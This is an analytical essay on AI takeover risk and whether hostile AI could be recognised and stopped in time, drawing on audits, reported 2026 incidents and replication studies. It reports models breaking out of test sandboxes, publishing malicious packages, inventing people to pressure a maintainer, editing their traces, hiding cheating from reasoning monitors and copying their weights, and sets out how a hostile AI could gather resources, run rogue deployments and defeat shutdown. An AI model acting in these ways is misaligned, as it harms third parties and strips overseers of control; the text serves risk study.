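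Carlsmith argues that an AI may also be impatient because continued training may change its goals even if it performs well to protect them, which lowers k. But an AI loses little when developers replace it if its successors will share its goals. This possibility is among those that worry Carlsmith most, because each generation could then leave the attack to the next.

Developers can also set traps, which are tests that look like chances to escape. If an AI believes that only one in twenty apparent opportunities is real, a plan that would otherwise have a 60% chance of working has only a 3% chance. This should discourage a hostile AI from attacking, but it won't reveal that the AI is hostile, because a patient AI that suspects traps everywhere will look exactly like a friendly one.

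The AIs that reveal their hostility early will therefore tend to be the impatient, mistaken or unambitious ones. Catching them shows that training can produce hostile goals, which should make people more suspicious of similar systems, but it does not show that testers could catch a hostile AI that was patient, well informed and ambitious. If an incident raised someone's estimate of the share of hostile systems from 1% to 10%, the chance that a system which had already passed the test was hostile would rise from 0.2% to 2.3%, as the table shows, even though nobody had learned anything new about that system.

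### Warning shots

A failed attack by an impatient AI would be a warning shot, meaning a survivable incident that reveals an AI's dangerous aims or abilities. People who want to wait before intervening are partly relying on getting one.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides the path to catastrophe into six steps and discusses warning shots as one thing that might interrupt it. In the fourth step, AI systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. In the fifth, this continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Carlsmith gave the fifth step a 40% chance if the first four happened. He therefore thought people would probably recover, but he saw a substantial risk that they wouldn't, even after damage too large to overlook.

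Waiting until hostility is visible may not work, because people who have noticed a problem still have to solve it, while their competitors have the same incentives as before to run powerful AI. Attempts to fix the AI can also remove the warning sign. Developers might train an AI until its visible misbehaviour stops, but this could either remove the hostile goal or teach the AI to hide it, and the AI's later good behaviour would be consistent with both.

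### Studying deception before it is lethal

Yudkowsky expects that many warnings will never come. He argues in point 13 of *AGI Ruin* that many alignment problems will appear only after AIs have begun to deceive people.

Christiano thinks this hardly changes the overall chance of success. If developers have a 50% chance of solving deception and, once they solve it, a 60% chance of solving everything else, their overall chance is 30%. The later problems stay hidden only if the developers have already failed to solve deception. Otherwise, they can study those problems normally.

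This reply works only if researchers can study deception while it is still safe. Yudkowsky's point is about problems that appear naturally in weak systems, but researchers can produce a deceptive AI on purpose instead of waiting for one to emerge.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could find an objective that a model had been trained to hide. The researchers trained the model to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that grade an AI's answers during training. The model learned from invented documents that these programs favoured odd features, such as chocolate in recipes, and it learned to exploit this. The researchers also trained it not to reveal its objective when asked. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using methods that included interpretability,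 attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not find it.

This supports Christiano, because a safe experiment on hidden goals produced usable methods. It also suggests that outsiders who can only talk to a rival's AI will recognise hostility later than its developers could, which matters if the outsiders are the ones planning to intervene. But the exercise used a single model that had a hidden goal, so it can't show how often auditors would wrongly report one in a model without it, and a likelihood ratio requires that rate too. The model was also not a schemer that had worked out for itself when to hide, so Yudkowsky could accept every result and still expect the methods to fail against such a schemer.

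### The incidents of summer 2026

In 2026 researchers could also study misbehaviour that nobody had planted. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, in an incident that included an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called this a warning shot. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

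In September Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident. The four incidents involved seven runs of tests in which a model tries to break into a fictional company and retrieve a piece of secret data. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most programmers install Python software. It tried to find money for a phone number so that it could register an email address, found a free email provider instead, and uploaded the package. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One of the machines leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.

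Throughout the run, Mythos 5 wrote that the internet around it was a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted that the model believed this, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and regretted making strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

Several experiments led to this change. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses it had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in about 1% of its actions. They then replayed the moment when the model committed to the malicious package, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its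 target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at around 45%.

If this had been an honest mistake, better evidence would have changed what the model did. But Mythos 5 did respond to some information. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, and 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

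Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. In the four incidents, it found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. By those findings, the models were misaligned but not hostile in the sense that matters here, since nothing suggested that they would disempower people if they could. Applying Bayes' rule with only H and F as hypotheses leaves out systems like these, which are dangerous but don't seek power over people. The incidents are mildly reassuring in one respect, because a model patiently hiding its hostility would be unlikely to risk exposure by attacking strangers for many hours for a test score.

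*Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes something closer to concealment. It covers 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models, which had internet access and no filters against misuse. In ten runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also left messages that later runs found and used.

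This is deception for the sake of an ordinary task. People would expect to see such deception before a treacherous turn, but they would also expect it from an AI that pursues every task too hard and never plans a takeover, so it is only modest evidence of real hostility. It is much stronger evidence that good behaviour in ordinary use does not guarantee good behaviour under pressure. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs.

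AISI researchers later rebuilt the situation as a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They saw similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its environment is simulated.

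### How long recognition took

These incidents also give some idea of how long recognition takes when a model is not trying very hard to hide. The unauthorised actions in AISI's test began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI and Anthropic published their analyses of what the behaviour showed about the model's alignment on 23 October, 87 days after the alert. One of Anthropic's incidents, in January 2026, went unnoticed until August.

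AISI's staff did not need the analysis before they acted. They saw the model doing something dangerous and could stop it without determining its ultimate goals. This supports the case for waiting, because people can recognize danger from an AI's acts long before anyone understands its goals. But stopping a test on one's own machines does little harm, and an intervention against another company or country would need a much stronger justification. Also, if an AI planned to act only once, there would be no early act to respond to.

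Anthropic reports that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, a faint sign of the problem, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Anthropic released that version, which employees found more usable, and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

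Something similar happened with an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before using it widely inside the company, but that the most worrying behaviour appeared only during monitored use afterwards. The institute concludes that developers should rely less on pre-release tests and more on monitoring deployed systems.

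Testers can do much better once they know what to look for. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking exercise, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 was therefore about 2.5 times as likely to produce a harmful run, and testers would soon be able to tell the two models apart from a series of independent runs. Tests of behaviour work well on a model that misbehaves openly. The rates themselves are less reliable, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

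### When a model suspects a test

How much an alignment test reveals about a model depends on whether the model behaves the same way outside the test. A model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour as a result. UK AISI calls this problem, known as evaluation awareness, a key issue for tests of alignment.

Newer models more often suspect that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its report on testing the model, describes more signs of this suspicion than in the model's predecessor. Anthropic found in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and warned that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

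Tests can still be useful when an AI often suspects it is being tested, because a hostile AI gains from its suspicion only if it can tell tests from real use. If it suspected a test 90% of the time both during tests and in real use, it would have to behave well in both or risk exposing itself. The important number is therefore the difference between the two rates. The rate in real use is hard to measure, because a model under study is already in a kind of test.

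In the summer's incidents, the models made the opposite error and mistook reality for a test. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will look better in the laboratory than it is. If a model instead does harm when it suspects a test, it may look worse in the laboratory, but it is dangerous outside if it cannot tell a test from reality. Anthropic found that in 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model acted recklessly or dishonestly, correctly believed its surroundings were simulated, and used this as an excuse.

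Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. This has been one of their best sources of evidence, but it can mislead. Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the record of the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. When the researchers presented their question as a private note that Mythos 5's operators would not read, the model admitted 27% of the time that it might be doing harm, compared with 13% otherwise.

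Training can also make written reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. When they penalised it for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, it learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning and went on cheating.

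Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model had greatly improved. The penalty had made clean reasoning more common among runs in which the model cheated, which moved the likelihood ratio of clean reasoning closer to 1. The model didn't need to be hostile or to plan anything for this to happen, since the penalty rewarded it for leaving the cheating out of its reasoning. Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning. A developer that had to show its AI had stopped misbehaving might be less careful.

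### Who has to be convinced

Some people need more confidence than others that an AI is hostile before they act. An engineer may halt a run on a private suspicion. A company will probably want most of its experts to agree before it gives up its best product. A government considering force against a foreign data centre may want proof it can show its allies and its own public.

These standards require very different amounts of evidence. Starting from a 1% chance of hostility, one flag from the test described above raises the chance to 14%, which justifies a closer look. Two independent flags raise it to 72%, and three to 98%. But flags are independent only if the tests fail for different reasons, and a hostile AI that can recognize one test can probably recognize others like it. A government that waits for the third flag may therefore wait far more than three times as long as an engineer who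 waits for the first.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, expects experts to still disagree about several fundamental questions of AI and its safety when it is too late to change course. Because of these disputes, Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME magazine, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50%, a figure he does not claim is precise. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and that they should pause AI development now instead of waiting to settle the disputes.

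Surveys support his claim that researchers disagree. Henry cites the largest so far, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Critics have complained that the survey's framing encouraged alarm. But researchers can disagree about the distant outcome and still agree that a particular model has just done something dangerous, as they largely did in the summer of 2026.

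It is harder to agree on what such an act reveals about a model's goals. Anthropic's researchers had complete records of the incidents, could replay any moment with altered evidence and could look inside the models, but they still sometimes disagreed about questions such as what it means for a model to believe something. Outsiders would have less information, and in a real crisis they would also have to work out whether an AI or a person was behind an attack.

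Irving's argument is therefore strongest against a plan that waits for experts to agree that a system is hostile. A plan that waits only for dangerous behaviour requires less, and governments have already reacted to such behaviour. The Record reports that the summer's disclosures "rattled policymakers" and raised questions about liability, disclosure and containment. AISI, which is part of a government, tightened its controls on internet access and began to introduce monitoring that can block a model's actions as they happen. These measures make the next incident easier to notice and stop, but a government would have to do much more to stop a hostile AI that had already left its developer's computers.

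## How quickly a hostile AI could gather resources

A hostile AI that had left its developer's computers would be harder to stop the more resources it had gathered. If it had one stolen server and no money, a security team could handle it. Somewhere between that and having a million servers, a fortune and allies in several governments, it might become impossible to stop.

### What a hostile AI would need

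A hostile AI would need computing power first, because it can do nothing unless a machine is running it. More computing power also lets it run more copies of itself at once. Money pays for computers and people. Human helpers can do things that software can't easily do, such as rent a building or show a passport at a bank. Access to institutions' systems, such as a company's payment system or an army's network, lets an AI use resources it doesn't own. Machines and factories would eventually let it do without people.

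A hostile AI doesn't need all of these to become unstoppable. It needs to survive every attempt to shut it down and to keep growing until it wins, whatever its opponents do. Survival alone is not enough. A program that nobody could remove from the world's televisions would be a permanent nuisance, but not a mortal threat if it could never do more than run on televisions.

Nobody knows how many resources a hostile AI would need to take over, but a smarter one would need fewer. Writers usually describe two routes to power, which differ mainly in how much the AI needs. On the sudden route, a superintelligence finds a weapon or trick that requires very few resources and takes over all at once. On the gradual route, AIs that may be no smarter than people collect computers, money and influence until they have more than their opponents.

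### The arithmetic of growth

Suppose a hostile AI starts with resources R0 and doubles them every d days. After t days it has

R(t) = R0 × 2^(t/d).

If it needs an amount Q to become unstoppable, it gets there after

t = d × log₂(Q/R0)

days, where the logarithm is the number of doublings. A system that starts with one ten-thousandth of what it needs is about 13.3 doublings away, because 2^13.3 is about 10,000. If it doubles its resources every day, it needs less than two weeks. If it doubles them every year, it needs 13 years. Everything therefore turns on the starting share and the doubling time.

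| Doubling time | Starts with 1/10,000 of what it needs | Starts with 1% | Starts with 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 13 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| 3 days | 40 days | 20 days | 6 days |
| 1 week | 13 weeks | 7 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 1 year | 13 years | 7 years | 2 years |
| 3 years | 40 years | 20 years | 6 years |

Exponential growth looks harmless for most of its course. An AI that starts with one ten-thousandth of the resources it needs still has only 1% of them when half the time has passed, and it has half of them one doubling before the end. Anyone who judges the danger by the AI's current resources will tend to act late.

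The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but the doubling time could shrink if the AI's work included research on making AI more efficient. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, this would happen if doubling the effort put into AI algorithms, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubled the algorithms' quality. The same chips could then do the work of twice as many AI researchers, who could find the next doubling, and so on until something else ran short. Estimates from past research don't settle whether the returns are high enough, but there is a good chance that they are.

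Small changes from one doubling to the next can greatly change the total time. If every doubling took 100 days, 13.3 doublings would take 1,330 days. If the first took 100 days and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, the total would be about 475 days. If each later one took 25% longer instead, the total would be about 20 years.

### A copy that escapes with little

An escaped copy of an AI starts in the worst position. *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, divides the copy's task into four parts. The AI must obtain its own weights (the large files of numbers that make up a trained model), run them on new machines, find the money or computing power for further copies, and keep its access while preventing people from regaining control.

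On 15 of the 20 task groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is lenient, since a model with a 7% chance on each attempt would meet it, but an escaped AI that could keep trying might need only one success. No model fooled an identity check with an invented face and a matching ID card, though the institute expected better image generators to change that.

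Models improved quickly on these tests. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of them, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They were better at getting computing power and money than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself spontaneously.

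In 2026 the research lab Palisade tested more of the steps in self-replication. It told AI agents to break into computers with planted security flaws, install a model there and start it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the best success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the 81%, but it installed Qwen, a freely available model from Alibaba, because it had no access to its own weights. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reports that two Qwen models copied themselves in 19% and 33% of attempts. One of them spread through computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

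Palisade also built a simulator that chains such results together. With an unlimited supply of targets, Opus would produce 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade presents this as an upper limit. Its targets had weak defences, and the agents knew which machines to attack. Outside that setup, an agent would have to find badly protected computers with powerful enough chips, and it would run out of them.

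In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade measured whether models could copy themselves, not whether they would choose to. The paper cites an experiment on the second question, in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

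### Spreading through cheap devices

An AI that could run on household electronics would have many more machines available to it. In the Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from copying themselves across such devices, with a doubling time of days. At three days per doubling, the copies would multiply 10,000-fold in 40 days. That is far slower than in Palisade's simulation, but switching off a data centre would not stop it.

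*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In one, researchers split a Google model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, and it worked, though slowly. In the other, they planted a self-copying program on one of eight cloud computers that imitated such devices. Of the freely available models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Based on the past rate of improvement, the researchers expected a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

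Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had launched the program themselves, told it to spread and left the target machines without passwords. He is right that the experiment does not show a small model spreading through defended devices. The doubling time of days is an estimate for a program that nobody has yet seen working.

The models that spread most easily are not the most dangerous. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion weights, about 190 times as many as the Google model. With the same number of weights per box, a single copy would fill about 2,900 television boxes. An AI of that size needs data centres, whose owners can watch for it. It could still use a swarm of smaller models to steal passwords and money.

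Some AI agents have even less to copy. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a LessWrong post, notes that text files of about 50 kilobytes define agents built with OpenClaw, a popular framework. An agent could easily send these files to another machine. But if the agent runs on a model rented from a company, the company can stop every copy by closing the accounts.

### How clean-up changes the growth rate

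Defenders also delete copies, and the growth formula leaves this out. If copies double every three days and defenders remove 10% of them each day, the doubling time rises to about five and a half days. If defenders remove 21% a day, the growth stops.

Slower clean-up can limit an outbreak without ending it. *AgentWorm* (2026) models malicious instructions that spread among AI agents, and treats them like a disease that agents can catch again after recovering. In this model the infected share settles at

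1 − γ/β,

where β is the rate at which infections spread and γ is the rate at which people clear them. If infections spread twice as fast as people clear them, half of all agents stay infected. Even under an assumption that the paper calls extreme, the share settled between 37% and 58%, depending on the AI model.

Clean-up would have to be thorough, because surviving copies can start again. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports experiments in which any one agent's attempt to break in was prone to fail, but the remaining copies could keep attacking a difficult target until they succeeded.

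In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) also quotes sceptics, who point out that the security around the agents in the summer's incidents was very lax. But a hostile AI would benefit from lax security too, so this is not very reassuring about how quickly it could grow.

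### A model inside its developer

An AI on its developer's own computers starts much closer to what it needs. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the research funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how close in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run the AI for

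10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. Whoever trained it could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the number of people who work for Google, over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

Suppose an AI needed as many copies as there are people of working age, about 5 billion. A single escaped copy would have to double 32 times to reach that number, but 300 million copies would have to double only about four times. Karnofsky's figures are rough, since he took them from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036. But the number of doublings is not very sensitive to them. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run, there would be about 30 million copies, and the AI would need about seven doublings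 instead of four.

Karnofsky uses these numbers to argue that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. Hundreds of millions of AIs with the skills of well-paid engineers and traders could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies of themselves on each one. Their economy might soon be as large as the human one. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

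The developer decides what an AI's copies work on, so a hostile AI would first have to divert them. Karnofsky suggests it might exploit security holes in the developer's servers and fake the evidence of its work. The developer would think the copies were earning it money when they were working for themselves.

OpenAI has already temporarily lost track of some of its agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the company was running tens of thousands of agents when a swarm formed and spread before the attack on Hugging Face. An outside team from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days reconstructing the events. METR has also studied "rogue deployments", in which AIs run inside a company without its knowledge or permission. Vermes reports in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More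 Advanced* that METR expects these to become substantially harder to remove within months.

A reader's comment on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises how Cotra thinks a rogue deployment could grow. AI agents would set it up secretly and compromise the systems that should detect it. The company would keep adding computing power and training better models, which would then help hide and expand the deployment. According to the comment, Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to establish a rogue deployment within six months, but she does not predict a takeover that soon.

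This AI would not need to break into anything outside the company, because the company would pay for its growth. But everything it had would be in buildings that belonged to somebody else, so if the company discovered it before any copies had left, cutting the power would be enough to stop it.

### A system trusted throughout the economy

Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work to make AIs numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. Companies would let AIs take part in important decisions and operate cars, robots and perhaps military drones. If these AIs were hostile, most would put off their treacherous turn until they could act together. People would occasionally catch one stealing or lying, but the world would not stop using AI. By the time the AIs acted, they might already have a quarter of what they needed, so two doublings would be enough.

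Most of the AIs' servers would still be in a few places that people could attack or switch off. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would need an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run computers and factories. Human allies could own it on paper, so the authorities might see only an ordinary business. It could grow until attacking it seemed too dangerous, as attacking many fairly small countries already does.

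Karnofsky thinks keeping AI scarce would not remove the danger. If people ran only a few human-level AIs, an AI that broke free would find most of the world's computers available and few competitors for them. Carl Shulman, another researcher, describes this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The AI would start with a tiny share of the resources it needed, but it could keep doubling them very quickly. From outside, it might look like a finance company renting a lot of servers.

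Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would coordinate against people, and his conclusion depends heavily on this. If only one AI in a hundred were hostile and the others reported it, the hostile ones would start with far fewer resources than all the AIs combined would have. They could not recruit openly, and each attempt to recruit would risk exposing them.

### Dependence on human infrastructure

Every hostile AI would begin on machines that people built and maintain. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself, because it would lose the people who run and repair power stations and make chips. The chips in data centres last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in history, with only a few important companies at each stage. Much of the necessary knowledge exists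 only in the minds of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship.

An AI with long-term goals would have to practise replacing all this first, and people would find it much easier to notice an AI making its own chips than one lying about its goals. A commenter complained that this argument overstates the difficulty because it leaves out how the AI might try to solve these problems. A determined AI could, for instance, stockpile chips to give itself more time.

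A hostile AI could also leave people alive and control them. AI Impacts replies that persuading or enslaving everyone with the relevant skills worldwide would be much harder than winning over a small group. But an AI that controlled governments and large companies would not have to persuade each engineer, because most of them could go on doing their usual jobs for their usual pay. Dependence on human workers is therefore a strong reason for a hostile AI to delay killing people, but a weaker reason to delay taking power. People could lose the ability to stop it years before it could manage without them.

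### How fast machines could multiply

Replacing people would require many robots. Robot production now doubles about every three years on average across robot types, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take 40 years. The supply of precision gears currently limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output, and production can't rise much faster than the current trend until new factories open.

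Full automation could be much faster. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government data on purchases between industries to estimate that an economy without human workers would double its physical output roughly every year. That would reduce the 40 years to 13.

Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, researchers at the institute Forethought, consider the case for even faster growth, with output doubling every week, in *When will AI transform the physical world?* They describe three phases, in which AIs first direct human workers, machines then build more machines without people, and factories finally assemble products with atomic precision. A hostile AI would have to get through the first two phases before it could use atomically precise manufacturing. Weekly doubling also could not continue for long, since a year of it would multiply output by 2⁵², or about 4.5 quadrillion,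 and natural resources would run out well before that.

How soon a hostile AI has enough resources depends on the one that takes longest to gather. Suppose it needs 10,000 times as many copies of itself, which double every three days, and ten times as many robots, which double every year. It will have enough copies after 40 days but enough robots only after 3.3 years. If it can get people to do the robots' work, it will have what it needs after 40 days.

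Armies could also give a hostile AI the machines it needs. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano thinks people may speed up an AI coup by letting AIs control killer robots, but he expects the coup to come less than a year sooner than in a world where AIs only do research. If he is right, keeping AIs away from weapons would delay a coup somewhat but would not remove the need for a quick response.

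### Whether friendly AIs would get there first

Christiano hopes that aligned AIs would use up the "free energy" before a hostile AI could. Once aligned AIs have secured the vulnerable computers, made the easy profits and taken over the jobs that were being done badly, a new hostile AI has to compete for everything and takes longer to double its resources.

Competition also raises the amount a hostile AI needs if it has to match opponents who are growing too. Suppose the AI doubles its resources every month while its opponents double theirs every two months. Its resources relative to theirs then double only every two months, so the 13.3 doublings take almost 27 months instead of 13. If both sides grow equally fast, the AI never catches up.

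This plan aims to leave no room for a hostile AI by removing what Shulman calls dry tinder before one appears. But it involves putting capable AIs almost everywhere, which is also how Karnofsky's gradual takeover begins. The two situations differ only in whether the AIs are friendly. If developers have made a mistake that affects most of their models, the plan would give hostile AIs nearly everything they need.

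Friendly AIs would have to obey the law, so they would leave illegal opportunities unused, and theft, blackmail and hijacking other people's computers would remain profitable. Defenders can remove some of these opportunities without exploiting them, since patching a computer denies it to a hacker as effectively as taking it over first. Making people resistant to bribery or threats is much harder.

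Competition works best against an AI that needs a large share of the world's resources. It would do far less to stop one clever enough to win with few resources, since such an AI might find a few hundred servers and a handful of willing criminals in almost any economy.

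## What can still be done once hostility is known

To stop a hostile AI, people must notice that something is wrong, work out what is happening, decide on a response and carry it out. The first two steps end in recognition, and the time taken by the last two is the response delay. In practice the steps overlap, since people who are sure that an AI is hostile may still be looking for its copies.

### Where a response loses time

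Detection is slow when it relies on information that passes through the AI. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper on what US authorities could do, describes a hypothetical agent that a mid-sized firm runs for commercial cyber operations. Over several weeks, the agent gets into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm sees nothing unusual even while the victims' defenders are already fighting the agent.

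Developers hope to save time through automation. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face incident and is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic shutdown could take seconds and wouldn't require an executive's approval. But it would also react to false alarms, and most alarms will be false as long as hostile systems are rare. A company that loses a day's work to each false alarm may soon make the system less sensitive.

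People usually take longer to understand a problem than to detect it, though they can sometimes act without understanding it, as AISI's staff did when they stopped their hacking tests in July 2026. But when an attack comes from an unknown source, people may have to find out who or what is behind it before they can choose a response.

Deciding to switch an AI off can take longer than any other step, because the people who could do it often have reasons not to. *Can we just pull the plug?* (2025), from the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off their sources of revenue. It says that when companies saw AIs planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident, such as that the AI was too incompetent to succeed. Such a reason may be correct, and an AI that fails in an artificial test has not harmed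 anyone. But a company can give the same reason after every failure until an AI succeeds.

A hostile AI could also interfere with the decision to shut it down. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways in which a shutdown by the developer can fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, the developer may be unable to act, the AI may have turned the developer's own monitoring and passwords against it, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. If these were independent accidents with a 10% chance each, all four would happen together in one case out of 10,000. But a hostile AI would try to cause them together by deceiving or coercing the people who could order a shutdown.

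*Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an AI that gains power very quickly. It suggests that faster ways of shutting down servers may be only a "minor palliative", and that the real remedy is to anticipate the problem and build cautiously. This may understate the value of speed. Since waiting can work only if R + D < N, responding one day faster helps as much as recognising the AI one day earlier. A faster shutdown is a minor help only if recognition comes so late that even an instant response would fail.

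### When people know where the AI is running

How long it takes to act depends mostly on where the AI is running. Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses from the most precise to the crudest.

| Response | Who carries it out | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the AI | Developer, or the firm using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
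| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it, and a court order takes time |
| Force other companies to cut its connections | Internet and data centre companies | There are many connections, and missing one is enough |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | The building has backup power, or the AI uses computers abroad |

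If an AI runs only on its developer's servers and the developer wants to stop it, the first three responses should be enough. Axios points out that even then no single switch shuts it down, because a powerful AI runs across many machines. But the developer controls all of them and can check afterwards that nothing is still running.

The white paper is mainly about a harder case, in which people can identify the AI's hardware but the developer doesn't control that hardware. In its example, a firm licensed a model from a developer, adapted it and ran it on rented space in somebody else's data centre. If no private company acts voluntarily, the realistic way to stop the AI is through the courts.

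Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could swiftly cut a data centre's electricity within the law. Even if officials had clear authority, cutting the power might not work, because backup generators and batteries can keep a data centre running. On-site backup power did this in two recent events in which data centres lost their connection to the grid. The officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more buildings could house a running copy than could have produced the original.

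The white paper grants that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. Its conclusions therefore apply to a moderately dangerous AI. This weakens the case for waiting, because the law would slow officials down most when a late response works best, which is when people can recognise the AI but it is still only moderately dangerous.

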